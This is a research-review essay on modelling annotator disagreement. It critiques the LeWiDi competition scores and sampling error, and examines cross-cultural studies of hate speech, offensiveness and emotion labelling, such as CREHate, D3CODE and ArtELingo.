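The Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi) competitions are the main public test of models of disagreement. Teams train on the same datasets, and the organisers score their predictions on texts whose labels the teams have not seen. *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (Leonardelli, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2023) describes the second edition, which had about 30 teams and four datasets with yes-or-no labels. The main score was cross-entropy. The baseline gave a probability of 1 to each dataset's more common answer.

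| Dataset | Texts with full agreement | Baseline | Overall winner (Duxy) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech about Brexit | 69% | 2.715 | 0.241 | 0.235 |
| Misogyny and sexism in Arabic tweets | 65% | 8.908 | 0.470 | 0.469 |
| Abuse of chatbots | 86% | 3.484 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Offensive tweets | 42% | 7.385 | 0.472 | 0.472 |

The baseline is extremely weak, which makes the margins over it look huge. It gives a probability of zero to answers that some annotators chose, which makes cross-entropy infinite unless the software replaces zero with a tiny number. A model that answered 0.5 for every text would score 0.69 on all four datasets (with natural logarithms). On the Arabic tweets, five of the 23 teams did worse than that.

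The top three teams were within 0.002 of each other on every dataset. Leonardelli and colleagues could say little about why these teams did well, because none of the top seven submitted a paper. The two highest-ranked teams trained on soft labels, but some of the lowest-ranked teams apparently did too.

The scores for different datasets are not comparable either. The best scores on the Arabic data and the offensive tweets are almost identical (0.469 and 0.472), but the second is only about half as far from perfect. In the Arabic data, three people labelled each tweet, so any disagreement was a two-to-one split, with an entropy of 0.64. About 35% of the tweets had such a split, so if the test tweets resemble the whole dataset, a perfect model would score about 0.35 × 0.64 = 0.22. The best team was 0.25 above that. Five people labelled each of the offensive tweets. They split three to two on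 a little under 30% of the tweets and four to one on a similar share. By the same calculation, a perfect score there would be about 0.34, and the best team was 0.13 above it.

The organisers also published F1 scores against the majority label, and the rankings by F1 and cross-entropy sometimes differed a lot. Two teams tied for the best F1 on the Arabic tweets (84.8 out of 100) but had a cross-entropy of 0.666, hardly better than answering 0.5 throughout. Leonardelli and colleagues examined the 14 best systems on texts where 40% to 60% of annotators chose each answer. The systems' single answers were wrong 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Some of these errors were unavoidable, because the organisers picked the "correct" label at random when annotators were tied.

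### The 2025 competition

The third edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, had fifteen teams and covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and inference. The organisers dropped cross-entropy after a 2024 comparison found that it had counterintuitive properties. For soft labels, they used Manhattan distance on irony and inference, and Wasserstein distance on sarcasm (rated 1 to 6) and paraphrase (rated −5 to 5). A separate ranking used per-annotator error. The stronger of the two baselines gave every item the most frequent distribution, or the most frequent label, in the training data.

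| Task and score | Baseline | Overall winner (Opt-ICL) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, Manhattan | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.422 |
| Sarcasm, Wasserstein | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| Paraphrase, Wasserstein | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 |
| Inference, Manhattan | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 |
| Irony, per-annotator error | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Sarcasm, per-annotator error | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.156 |
| Paraphrase, per-annotator error | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
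| Inference, per-annotator error | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL, the language model with two extra rounds of training, came first in both rankings, and DeMeVa, which put each annotator's past labels in a prompt, came second. Twinhter, a BERT model trained on text-annotator pairs, scored best on paraphrase and inference. Those two datasets have only four annotators each, and the leading systems could use the annotators' written explanations, which most datasets lack.

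Irony was much harder to predict. The data for this task, the closest of the four to a cross-cultural one, came from 506 annotators and nine languages, with about five annotators per text. Opt-ICL did only slightly better than a baseline that always gave the same answer, mispredicting 29 answers in 100 compared with 32. No other team was significantly better than the baseline.

The irony results also show that the two kinds of score measure different abilities. PromotionGo tied for first place on soft labels (0.428) without using any information about annotators. It trained its models to minimise the same kind of distance that the organisers measured. Another team, BoN Appetit, beat the baseline on soft labels (0.466 against 0.518) but was much worse than the baseline at predicting individual annotators' labels (0.414 against 0.316).

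Neither edition included an emotion dataset. In 2025, every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the scores don't measure how well the systems would predict a new annotator's answers.

### A perfect pooled score can hide cultural blindness

All the leaderboard scores above are pooled across all annotators. In the invented example, a model with no information about the two countries can get a perfect pooled score. The table gives Manhattan distances for three models. The pooled score weights each country by its number of annotators.

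| Model | Amusement / anger in A | Amusement / anger in B | Pooled distance | Distance for A | Distance for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0.60 / 0.40 | 0 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Right for each country | 0.86 / 0.14 | 0 / 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Badly wrong about both | 0.43 / 0.57 | 1 / 0 | 0 | 0.86 | 2.00 |

The model in the last row predicts that everyone in country B is amused, when they are all angry. Its errors about country A cancel this out, so it gets the same pooled score as the model that is right about both countries. A group-wise score, calculated separately for each country, distinguishes the three models.

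The Brexit data contains a real case of this kind. Three of its annotators were Muslim immigrants in the UK, and the other three were a control group. Whenever the groups disagreed completely about a tweet, all three immigrants saw hate speech and none of the control group did. The soft label for such a tweet is 0.5, which a tweet that divides both groups can also get. A model that predicts 0.5 has a distance of 0 from the pooled label but 1 from each group's own label. With three people per group, this is weak evidence about Muslim immigrants in general, but it shows a disagreement between groups that the competition's main score could not measure.

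Per-annotator error is more informative here. In the invented example, predicting amusement for everyone gives an error of 0.4, while predicting amusement for country A and anger for country B gives 0.1. But the error is an average over people. If 95 of 100 annotators came from country A and five from country B, being wrong about all five would add only 0.05 to the error. That is more than the winning margin on irony, but it is easy to miss in a total of 0.29. Researchers need to break down per-annotator error by group too.

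Xu and Jurgens find that studies with group-level scores mostly describe the gaps between groups without defining what result would count as fair. They also mention newer measures of whether a model's predicted annotators agree with each other in the same pattern as the real ones. Such a measure should detect a model that predicts the same answer for every annotator, because its predicted annotators would all agree.

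### The target is only an estimate

So far, the annotators' shares have served as the correct answer, but they come from a small sample of the people who could have labelled the text. If the true share in the population is q, the standard error of the share among n randomly chosen annotators is √(q(1 − q)/n). The table shows this standard error for q = 0.5, along with the average Manhattan distance between the annotators' shares and the answer of a perfect model, which is 0.5.

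| Annotators | Standard error of the share | Average distance of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 30 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

If people are evenly split on a text, three annotators cannot reproduce that split, so even a perfect model will not match their shares. This mismatch is smaller for texts on which most people agree. Still, the irony texts had about five annotators each, so a good part of the winning system's distance of 0.422 is probably sampling error that no model could remove.

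Chance errors tend to cancel out over thousands of texts, so large differences between systems survive them, but small differences may not. On paraphrase, a dataset of 500 question pairs, three systems scored 0.983, 1.120 and 1.200, and the organisers' significance test placed them in a tie for first. The same four people labelled every pair, so even a clear winner might have lost if four other people had done the labelling.

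Sampling error can also favour the wrong model. Suppose that 90% of a population would label a text as angry, and three people label it. All three will choose anger 73% of the time. A model that correctly predicts 0.9 has an average Manhattan distance of 0.29, while one that predicts 1 averages 0.20. Collecting more texts of this kind would only make the wrong ranking more certain. Cross-entropy doesn't have this flaw, because on average no prediction scores better than the true share. The 2025 organisers' score is easier to read, but it gives overconfident models an advantage on texts where people mostly agree. The sum of squared differences, which Kohli reports as the Brier score, avoids both this problem and infinite values.

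Identifying contested items takes even more annotators. Kohli found that item entropies based on three annotators correlated at only 0.44 with those based on all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with ten annotators and 0.85 with twenty. Ranking models by how well they identify contested items would be very unreliable on a typical emotion dataset with three to five labels per item.

This problem is worst for group-wise scores, because they divide an already small pool of annotators. If opinion in two countries is evenly split, a perfect model will have an average distance of 0.14 for a country with 30 annotators and 0.50 for a country with three. The model would look biased against the smaller group, even though the groups differ only in sample size. Researchers can avoid this by scoring every country against the same number of randomly drawn annotators.

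Researchers can also measure how far people differ from each other. *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025) found a total variation distance of 0.49 between a group of language models and human annotators, only slightly more than the 0.45 between two sets of the human annotators. With broader categories, the models were clearly further from the humans (0.32) than the humans were from each other (0.19). For cultural comparisons, researchers would need to split the annotators this way within each country, which is hardly possible with three annotators.

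## Does an annotator's country predict what they find offensive?

Labels from two countries may differ only because each country had few annotators, and a different few would have answered differently. For offensiveness and hate speech, researchers have collected enough labels in enough countries to check how much of the difference is due to chance. The results differ considerably depending on whether the question is about a country's average opinion or one resident's opinion.

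### How often small groups differ by luck

Suppose that 60% of people in each of two countries would call a certain post offensive, so the two countries have the same opinion. A dataset maker asks five people in each country and keeps the majority answer. The probability that at least three of the five say "offensive" is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

where 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to pick which three or four people say it. The countries get different labels if one majority says "offensive" and the other doesn't, which can happen in two ways:

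2 × 0.683 × 0.317 = 0.433

So the two labels will differ about 43% of the time, even though the countries do not differ. This figure falls as people agree more about the post.

| Share who find the post offensive, in both countries | Chance that two majorities of five differ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 43% |
| 70% | 27% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 2% |

Larger groups help, but slowly. With 25 people per country and a share of 60%, the majorities still differ about 26% of the time.

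A real difference in opinion between two countries makes their majority labels differ only a little more often. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in the other find a post offensive, the majority labels from five annotators in each country will differ 57% of the time, compared with 43% if the rate were 60% in both. One post therefore shows almost nothing about whether the countries differ, and a study needs hundreds. Majority labels can also hide a difference. If 55% of people in one country and 95% in the other find a post offensive, large enough groups of annotators will label it "offensive" by majority in both countries.

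A claim about culture therefore needs a comparison with groups that have nothing to do with culture. The usual method is to shuffle the annotators into random groups of the same size and see how often these disagree. In the invented example, four of ten people heard anger in "You finally made it on time", including all three from country B. If you picked three of the ten at random, the chance that all three heard anger would be 1 in 30. Finding one such sentence in a dataset of 100 is weak evidence of a difference between the countries, because about three would show the same pattern by luck.

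### Five countries that share a language

*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung et al., 2023) compares hate speech labels from the UK, the US, Australia, Singapore and South Africa. Its dataset, CREHate, has 1,580 English posts, each with five "hate" or "non-hate" labels from each country. Of these, 980 came from an earlier dataset that mostly reflects North America. The other 600, 150 from each country except the US, came from Reddit and from YouTube comments on news videos. To find these 600 posts, the researchers asked local people which groups are often targets of hate in their country and which words people use for those groups.

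The majority labels of all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts, and those of four countries matched on another 25.5%. Agreement between pairs of countries averaged 78.8%, ranging from 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) to 83.7% (Australia and the UK).

For the comparison, Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 labels on each post, drew two random groups of five, and took the majority label in each. They repeated this 100,000 times for the whole dataset. Random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Average agreement between pairs of countries was 2.58 standard deviations lower (the paper also gives the figure as 2.62).

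Countries disagreed on about 21% of posts and random groups on about 19%, so the first figure alone greatly overstates how much the countries differ. Comparing the two figures is a good test of whether country matters at all, but a poor measure of how much, because the random groups also contain people from different countries. If two countries gave opposite answers to every post, random groups from a large mixed pool would disagree only about half the time, even though country explained all the disagreement.

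The average also conceals large differences between the pairs.

| Pair | Distance from the random-group average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Australia and UK | 3.22 above |
| US and UK | 1.77 above |
| UK and Singapore | 5.01 below |
| South Africa and Singapore | 8.44 below |

Australians and Britons agreed with each other more than random groups did, while Singapore's labels differed from those of the other countries. If two countries differed only by chance, each would be the stricter one in about half of their disagreements. In eight of the ten pairs, one country was stricter significantly more often than the other.

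### Why does Singapore stand apart?

Lee and colleagues compared the agreement figures with an index of cultural distance, which combines countries' scores on surveys of work-related values. The further apart two countries were on the index, the less their annotators tended to agree about hate speech (a correlation of −0.66, p = 0.039).

This result depends almost entirely on Singapore. The four pairs that include Singapore have distances between 2.2 and 3.8, and the other six are all below 0.5, so the correlation mainly reflects how Singapore differs from the other countries. Among Singapore's pairs, the order is wrong in at least one case, because South Africa is the closest to Singapore on the index but agrees with it the least. The ten pairs also come from only five countries, so they are not independent and the p-value is probably too low.

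Culture is also not the only thing that distinguished Singapore's annotators.

| Country | Recruitment platform | Annotators | Aged 20–29 | Krippendorff's alpha within the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Prolific | 405 | 28% | 0.43 |
| Australia | Prolific | 216 | 52% | 0.41 |
| South Africa | Prolific | 173 | 73% | 0.35 |
| US | Mechanical Turk | 166 | 3% | 0.46 |
| Singapore | Tictag | 103 | 60% | 0.34 |

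Lee and colleagues acknowledge that each platform has its own kind of worker, and only Singapore's annotators came from Tictag. The platform can't explain everything, since Americans from Mechanical Turk agreed well with Britons from Prolific. Age doesn't explain why agreement was lowest between Singapore and South Africa, because both had young annotators. But Singaporeans also agreed least among themselves. This makes the majority vote of five annotators less stable, which would lower Singapore's agreement with every other country even if its average opinion were the same.

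The small number of annotators is a more serious problem. Singapore's 7,900 labels came from 103 annotators, an average of 77 each, compared with about 20 in the UK. A few unusually strict Singaporeans could have influenced hundreds of posts. The random groups mix individual labels separately for each post, which spreads a strict annotator's labels across groups, while the real Singapore group keeps them together. This makes the random groups look more alike than random groups of people would. A fairer test would move whole annotators, with all their labels, between groups. This would very likely shrink the gap of 8.44 standard deviations between Singapore and South Africa, but the gap is large enough that some of it would probably remain.

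### Disagreeing about a post or not understanding it

A person may label a post "non-hate" because it seems harmless or because they don't know the slur in it. One British post in CREHate contains a slur for Travellers. Most Australian annotators labelled it "non-hate", while most annotators in each of the other four countries labelled it "hate". Australians may not know the word or may find it milder, or the five who labelled the post may be unrepresentative.

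Annotators could also answer "I don't know", which gives some idea of how often they lacked the knowledge to judge a post. South Africans gave this answer for about 4% of labels on South African posts, compared with 14% for Australians and 13% for Britons. Annotators from the four countries that supplied posts used it least on posts from their own country. So some of the apparent cultural difference in judgment comes from differences in knowledge.

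The "I don't know" rate probably understates the problem. In the instructions, the researchers warned annotators that giving this answer repeatedly could get their work rejected. Americans used it for only 3% of labels on South African posts, though they are unlikely to know South African politics better than Australians do. Lee and colleagues suggest that the experienced Mechanical Turk workers they hired may have avoided the answer. The researchers also kept collecting labels until each post had five labels of "hate" or "non-hate" from each country, so the final labels come only from people who felt able to answer or who guessed.

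Another difficulty is that annotators were asked to predict other people's views, as with the average reader in EmoBank. Everyone received the same definition of hate speech, followed by this request: "Try to think how the people from your nationality would think about the sentences." These predictions could exaggerate differences between countries, if annotators play up a national stereotype, or understate differences within a country.

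Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 posts on which countries disagreed, to find out why. They attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity, most often sarcasm, and 38% to subjectivity, such as personal bias on a divisive topic. These are the researchers' guesses, since nobody asked the annotators. A sarcastic remark can also split people within a country, so many of these posts might divide any two groups.

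### Could a language model tell the countries apart?

Lee and colleagues tested whether language models agreed more with some countries' labels than with others'. Their best model was the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023, so the results are weak evidence about models in use today. They asked this model whether each post was hate speech, first without mentioning a country and then with a country named in the prompt.

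| Labels from | Accuracy, no country named | Accuracy, that country named |
|---|---|---|
| US | 80.64% | 80.26% |
| UK | 79.66% | 79.66% |
| South Africa | 78.03% | 77.44% |
| Australia | 78.02% | 77.95% |
| Singapore | 74.65% | 73.27% |

GPT-4 agreed with Singapore's labels six percentage points less often than with American labels. Less stable majorities in Singapore would explain some of this gap, so Lee and colleagues also looked only at posts on which all five annotators from a country agreed. The gap remained, with GPT-4 matching 95% of the American labels and 87% of Singapore's. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4's judgments were closer to the American annotators'.

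The pattern did not hold for every model. GPT-3.5 matched Singaporean labels slightly better than American ones (71.9% against 70.6%), and for a smaller model, Flan-T5, the scores for all five countries were within about one point of each other.

Naming the country in the prompt did not help in any of the five cases. It changed 6.5% to 8% of GPT-4's answers, but evidently not in the right direction. The model adapted little to the country named. When the prompt named Singapore, its agreement with Singapore was 73%, about the same as the 74% agreement between South Africa's majority and Singapore's. The evidence on naming a country for emotion is separate and more recent.

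Training smaller models on the labels worked better. One method puts a country tag such as "[SG]" before the post and trains the model on the label from that country. With this method, a version of RoBERTa (a relative of BERT) that had already been trained on tweets reached an average macro-F1 of 75.6 across the five countries, compared with 71.5 for separate models trained on one country each.

This doesn't show that the model learned how the countries differ, because the tagged model had five times as many labels to learn from as each separate model. The published comparison lacks a control model trained on all the labels without tags, which would give the same answer for every country. The test set had only about 240 posts, so differences of two or three points could also be due to chance. Two designs that predict all five countries' labels at once, trained on the same data, averaged 74.5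 and 74.8.

### Twenty-one countries and eight regions

*Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) covered far more of the world, with 4,309 participants from 21 countries in eight regions. It recruited everyone through the same platform, which avoids one of CREHate's problems. Each person rated 40 English social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". At least three people in each region rated every comment. The dataset, D3CODE, is public.

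People in the Arab countries and Latin America gave the highest average ratings, 1.19 and 1.13 on a scale starting at 0. The lowest averages, both 0.80, were in Oceania and the "Sinosphere" (here China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam). Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, even after Davani and colleagues adjusted for age, gender and self-reported social and economic status. The regions still differed, though somewhat less, among the half of participants who received a definition of extremely offensive language.

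With well over 100,000 ratings, however, even very small differences become statistically significant. The largest gap between regions is 0.39 points, about 0.3 times the standard deviation of individual ratings, so a person from Egypt and a person from Japan will often rate a comment in the opposite order from their regions' averages.

The country results are also sensitive to including China, where the average rating was below 0.6. Davani and colleagues suspect that this low average may partly reflect the people they recruited, since about two thirds were between 30 and 50. Annotators in countries culturally closer to the US tended to give lower ratings, but this trend was significant only without China. Ratings were also higher in more individualistic countries, which is a little puzzling because countries culturally close to the US tend to be individualistic. With 21 countries and six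 cultural dimensions to test, these correlations are suggestive at best.

All participants read the comments in English and said that they read and wrote it very well. Companies often collect labels this way, but it makes cultural differences harder to measure. Fluent English speakers in Brazil or Vietnam are probably more educated and more used to American websites than other people there, so the study may understate how much the countries differ. But an insult may have less force in a second language, which could create a difference that would disappear if people read comments in their own language. Weak English can't fully explain the low ratings, because Australians and New Zealanders gave ratings as low as those from the Sinosphere. The comments came from existing English datasets, so the study doesn't test what people would find offensive in Arabic or Portuguese.

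### People within a region hardly agree

Average ratings show which regions are stricter overall. Two regions could have the same average and still object to different comments. To detect this, researchers compare agreement about particular comments within a group and across groups:

ratio = agreement among people in the group / agreement between people in the group and people outside it

Both figures are corrected for chance. A ratio above 1 means people agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders. The same formula also works for groups that aren't based on region, such as people with similar moral values who live in different parts of the world.

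In D3CODE, agreement within regions is only about 0.09 to 0.14, so two people from the same region agree barely more than chance would predict. The ratio of within-region to cross-region agreement does not show this. If agreement is 0.12 within a region and 0.10 across regions, the ratio is 1.2, which is easy to misread as a clear sign of a shared culture.

Agreement within countries was much higher in CREHate, at 0.34 to 0.46. The two studies asked different questions, which probably explains much of the difference. CREHate gave everyone a definition and only two possible answers. Davani and colleagues used a five-point scale, gave half their participants no definition, and chose half of the comments because earlier annotators had disagreed about them. They also grouped participants by region, which is a looser grouping than country. Their "Indian Cultural Sphere", for example, consists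 of India and Singapore.

### Real differences that predict little

Davani and colleagues also found that differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in ratings, differences between countries for 2.9% and differences between regions for 0.7%. The rest came from differences between comments and from unexplained variation.

These figures make it possible to see how country averages can differ reliably while a person's country says little about that person. Country and region together account for 3.6%. In an average over n people, individual differences partly cancel out, and their variance falls to 39.5/n. Leaving aside the variation between comments, the share of the variance that comes from country and region is therefore

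3.6 / (3.6 + 39.5/n)

| People in the average | Share from country and region |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 3 | 21% |
| 100 | 90% |

With 100 people per country, the differences between averages mostly reflect real differences between countries and regions. With only three, as in many datasets, they mostly reflect who happened to take part. Where people live accounts for 8% of the variation in how strict individuals are.

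Suppose a country's people are stricter than average by one standard deviation of these country and region effects. If strictness follows a normal distribution, a random person from that country will be stricter than a random person from an average country 58% of the time, compared with 50% if country made no difference.

This calculation measures only how strict people are in general. Differences in which comments they object to are part of the unexplained variation. CREHate comes closer to measuring those differences because it compares countries post by post.

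Davani and colleagues gave every annotator a questionnaire that scores six moral concerns from 1 to 5. Two of these concerns, care (avoiding harm to others) and purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination), were linked to both the annotators' region and their ratings. They conclude that moral values matter far more than geography, and that an individual's values matter more than their country's.

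Their figures support a weaker claim. Someone whose care score is one point above their country's average rates comments 0.14 points higher, which is statistically significant. Ratings are 0.27 points higher in a country whose average care score is one point higher. This effect is larger but not significant, probably because there are only 21 countries, compared with thousands of individuals.

The individual effect is also small. Even if care scores had a standard deviation of a full point, they would explain a variance of only 0.14² ≈ 0.02. The ratings have a variance of about 1.4 to 2.2, depending on the region, so care scores would explain roughly 1% of it, less than the 3.6% from country and region. Most of the 39.5% must therefore come from something else. Some of it may come from how people use a five-point scale, as in the Polish study of emotion ratings.

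### Does knowing the group help once the person is known?

The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from group averages. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 55% in another find a post offensive. A large survey would detect this difference. But the best guess about any one person would be "offensive" in both countries, so knowing the country would not make your guesses more accurate. It would help only if you had to state a probability, and then only slightly. Even if the shares were 60% and 45%, with equally many people from each country, knowing the country would raise your accuracy only from 52.5% to 57.5%.

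Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether adding group membership improves a per-annotator model. They used toxicity labels from 5,002 people in the US, who each labelled about 22 comments. Their baseline was the shared network with a separate final layer for every annotator. They then added a layer for each group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34, between the shared encoder and the annotators' own layers. As a control, they trained the same network with people shuffled randomly among the groups.

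The table gives macro-F1 on individual labels, out of 100.

| Annotators | No group layer | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Aged 18–24 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Aged 25–34 | 66.7 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and the results for education and sexual orientation were similar. Where the real groups seemed to help, as with the youngest annotators, the shuffled groups helped just as much, so the improvement must have come from the extra layer.

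The design limits what this can show, though. As described, the group layer is linear, and so is each annotator's own layer. If W_g is the group layer, w_j the annotator's layer and h_i the text, the annotator's score for the text is

w_j · (W_g h_i) = (W_gᵀ w_j) · h_i

so an annotator's own layer could already represent anything that the two layers represent together. The group layer could help only by letting people learn from others in their group. One would expect that to be useful for annotators with about 22 labels each, so the lack of any improvement does count against gender, age, education and sexual orientation as useful groups here. It doesn't rule out combinations of these, such as young women without a degree, which the study did not test. Orlikowski and colleagues also expect group layers to be more useful when the comments are about the groups themselves.

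The model also had each person's own labels. If someone's answers already show that they are strict about swearing, their age adds little. Age or country may still help with a new user who has not labelled anything. Orlikowski and colleagues mention an earlier study by Gordon and others in which group information did improve predictions on the same data. But that study compared its model with one that predicted a single combined label for everyone, so the two results are compatible.

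Results with larger models have been similar so far. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) trained large language models to predict individual people's judgments of texts. Telling the model a person's gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve its predictions, while training it on the person's own labels improved them by a relatively large margin. This also casts doubt on demographic prompting, which means describing a person to a language model and asking how that person would answer. If a description adds little after the model has been trained on this task, it is unlikely to work much better without training.

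Neither study shows whether country predicts what annotators find offensive. Orlikowski and colleagues used only annotators who lived in the US, and *Beyond Demographics* did not include country among its attributes. Country could be more informative than gender or age, since people in different countries often know different slurs and political parties. The variance figures from the 21 countries suggest that country won't help much in predicting how strict a person is overall, but it could still help predict how they rate particular posts.

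D3CODE would suit a direct test of this question, because thousands of people from many countries each rated 40 comments. Researchers could add a layer for each country to a model, compare it with a version in which the annotators' country labels are shuffled, and score each country separately. They could then repeat the test on people whose ratings the model had never seen.

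## Do people of different cultures read different emotions, and can a model be trained to show it?

A country's average strictness about offensive posts predicts little about how strict any one resident is. The debate over whether culture affects how people read emotion is much older than the one about offensiveness, and most of its evidence concerns faces and voices rather than written text.

### Shared expressions or learned categories

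The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that people everywhere recognise anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise from the same facial expressions. Dacher Keltner and Alan Cowen distinguish many more emotions and think they blend into one another, but find that cultures share most of the expressions they study. Lisa Feldman Barrett and Batja Mesquita hold that emotion categories come from culture. Barrett argues that people learn concepts such as "anger" from those around them and use them to interpret sensations and situations, so no single expression means anger everywhere. Mesquita stresses that many cultures treat an emotion as something that happens between people more than within one person.

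A 2002 meta-analysis by Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady gives both sides some support. People recognised emotions across cultures at rates better than chance, but they were more accurate when the person expressing the emotion came from their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other. Accuracy meant matching the emotion that researchers had assigned to each expression, which assumes that there is a correct answer.

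In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) argue for similarity across cultures. They showed 2,185 short videos to 1,332 people who took an English-language survey, mostly in North America and Europe, and to 61 people in Japan. Participants filmed their own faces and chose from 34 emotions to describe what they felt. The researchers found 21 dimensions of feeling that appeared in both languages. Facial movements in Japan often differed in intensity but accompanied similar feelings. However, the researchers had told everyone to use their faces expressively, so the recordings are weak evidence of how people express emotion spontaneously.

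To compare the two surveys, Cowen and colleagues corrected for disagreement within each group:

adjusted correlation = correlation across groups / √(correlation within group 1 × correlation within group 2)

Suppose that disgust ratings correlate at only 0.20 between two people from the same group and at 0.18 between two people from different groups. Dividing the second figure by the first gives an adjusted correlation of 0.90. This adjustment is a fair way to compare groups, but the result can be high even when individuals agree only weakly. In the video study, one American's facial reaction captured 14.5% of the variation in the American average, and one Japanese participant's captured 3.1% of the variation in the Japanese average.

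Gosetti and Jack (2026), in *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, argue against universal facial expressions, drawing mostly on their own group's experiments. (SIAs are socially interactive agents, such as robots and animated characters.) In these experiments, a computer generates faces with random movements, and each participant says what the faces express. After a typical run of about 1,200 trials, the researchers calculate which movements that person associates with an emotion. Across more than 60 emotions, Western European and East Asian participants shared four underlying patterns, but each culture added its own "accents". For example, both expected smiling and raised cheeks for delight, but Western participants also expected raised eyebrows and an open mouth. When the researchers gave an animated character expressions fitted to East Asian participants,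 East Asian users recognised its emotions more accurately than with the standard "universal" set.

The two findings are easier to reconcile than the two theories, because a person can recognise an expression as delight even if they would have expected a different one. Neither study establishes how people read emotion in sentences. Someone who recognises an angry face from any country may still miss the reproach in "You finally made it on time", because it depends on what lateness means and how people tease each other in the speaker's culture.

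### What one pool of annotators can show

GoEmotions shows why cultural differences in reading emotion matter for text. Its labels record what native English speakers from India thought Reddit users were expressing, but developers who use the labels have little reason to consider where the annotators were from.

Demszky and colleagues tested whether their 27 emotions were distinct by randomly splitting the judgments of each comment into two sets and looking for patterns that appeared in both. All 27 dimensions were statistically significant, which is good evidence that the annotators used the emotion words consistently. But both sets came from the same pool of annotators, so a reading common in India and rare in the US would look just as consistent as one that everybody shares.

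The cited study on the similarity of Indian and US judgments doesn't fill this gap, because it was about tone of voice and distinguished only 12 kinds of emotion. Recognising sarcasm about an American football team takes much more local knowledge than hearing that a voice is sad.

So we can infer how this pool of annotators read the comments, and that a model trained on their labels will tend to label new comments in a similar way. We can't tell whether American annotators would have chosen different labels.

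Researchers could test for an effect of country by asking new annotators in both India and the US to label a few thousand of the same comments under the original instructions. The difference between the old and new Indian labels would show how much labels change when only the individuals do, which is the same idea as the random-group test for offensiveness. Only a larger difference between the Indian and US labels would suggest that country matters. Even then, the test wouldn't show which group was closer to what the writers felt, because nobody asked them.

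### The same artworks in three languages

*ArtELingo* (Mohamed, Abdelfattah and colleagues, 2022) extends an existing set of English emotion labels for about 80,000 artworks with Arabic labels, mainly from Saudi Arabia and Egypt, and Chinese labels from China. Annotators chose the main emotion a work made them feel, from four positive emotions, four negative ones and "other", and wrote a caption explaining why. More than 51,000 works have at least five labels in each of the three languages.

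One black-and-white picture shows bare trees. An English annotator and a Chinese annotator both chose sadness, and their captions mention erosion, dead trees and snow. An Arabic annotator chose contentment and admired the detail of the forest. With one person per language, this could be individual taste. But across the whole dataset, annotators agreed more within a language than across languages.

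The amount of disagreement varied with the kind of artwork. Mohamed and colleagues selected the 2,000 works with the lowest agreement. Landscapes made up only 10% of these, compared with 21% of all the works, while sketches made up 11%, compared with 6% overall, and religious paintings 13%, compared with 10%. This measure combines disagreement between languages with disagreement within them, so the high figure for sketches may only mean that sketches are ambiguous.

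The researchers also tested whether a model benefits from a separate output for each culture. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, to predict an annotator's emotion from the caption. One version had a single output for everyone. Another shared most of the network across languages but had separate final layers for English, Arabic and Chinese. The table gives accuracy on individual labels.

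| Language of the caption | One shared output | That language's own output | Better of the other two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Arabic | 55.8% | 54.2% | 47.8% |
| Chinese | 92.7% | 92.4% | 91.4% |

Separate outputs did slightly worse than a shared output in all three languages. But the model's input included a caption in the annotator's own language, so even with a shared output it could distinguish Arabic speakers from English speakers and adjust its predictions. The experiment therefore can't show what a model without information about the annotator's group would have missed.

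The last column doesn't isolate culture either. The English output predicted Arabic annotators' labels 6.4 percentage points less accurately than the Arabic output did. Some of that gap may reflect different feelings about art, but some may come from difficulty with the language, because the English output was never trained on an Arabic caption.

Captions also reveal much of the answer, as when one says that a painting makes people happy. This may explain why accuracy was so much higher in Chinese than in English or Arabic, and it means that the 92.7% accuracy in Chinese doesn't measure how well the model understands Chinese viewers. A better test would show the model only the painting and ask it to predict how each group would respond.

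Still, the three outputs are useful for generating hypotheses. They agreed most of the time, but for an English caption about a woman without clothes, the English and Chinese outputs were amusement and the Arabic output was disgust. About 15% of the cases in which the model predicted disgust for Arabic and amusement for English involved nude paintings. For an Arabic caption about a girl with a cross stamping on the devil, the English and Arabic outputs were awe and the Chinese output was fear. Researchers would need to check these predictions against labels from people in each group.

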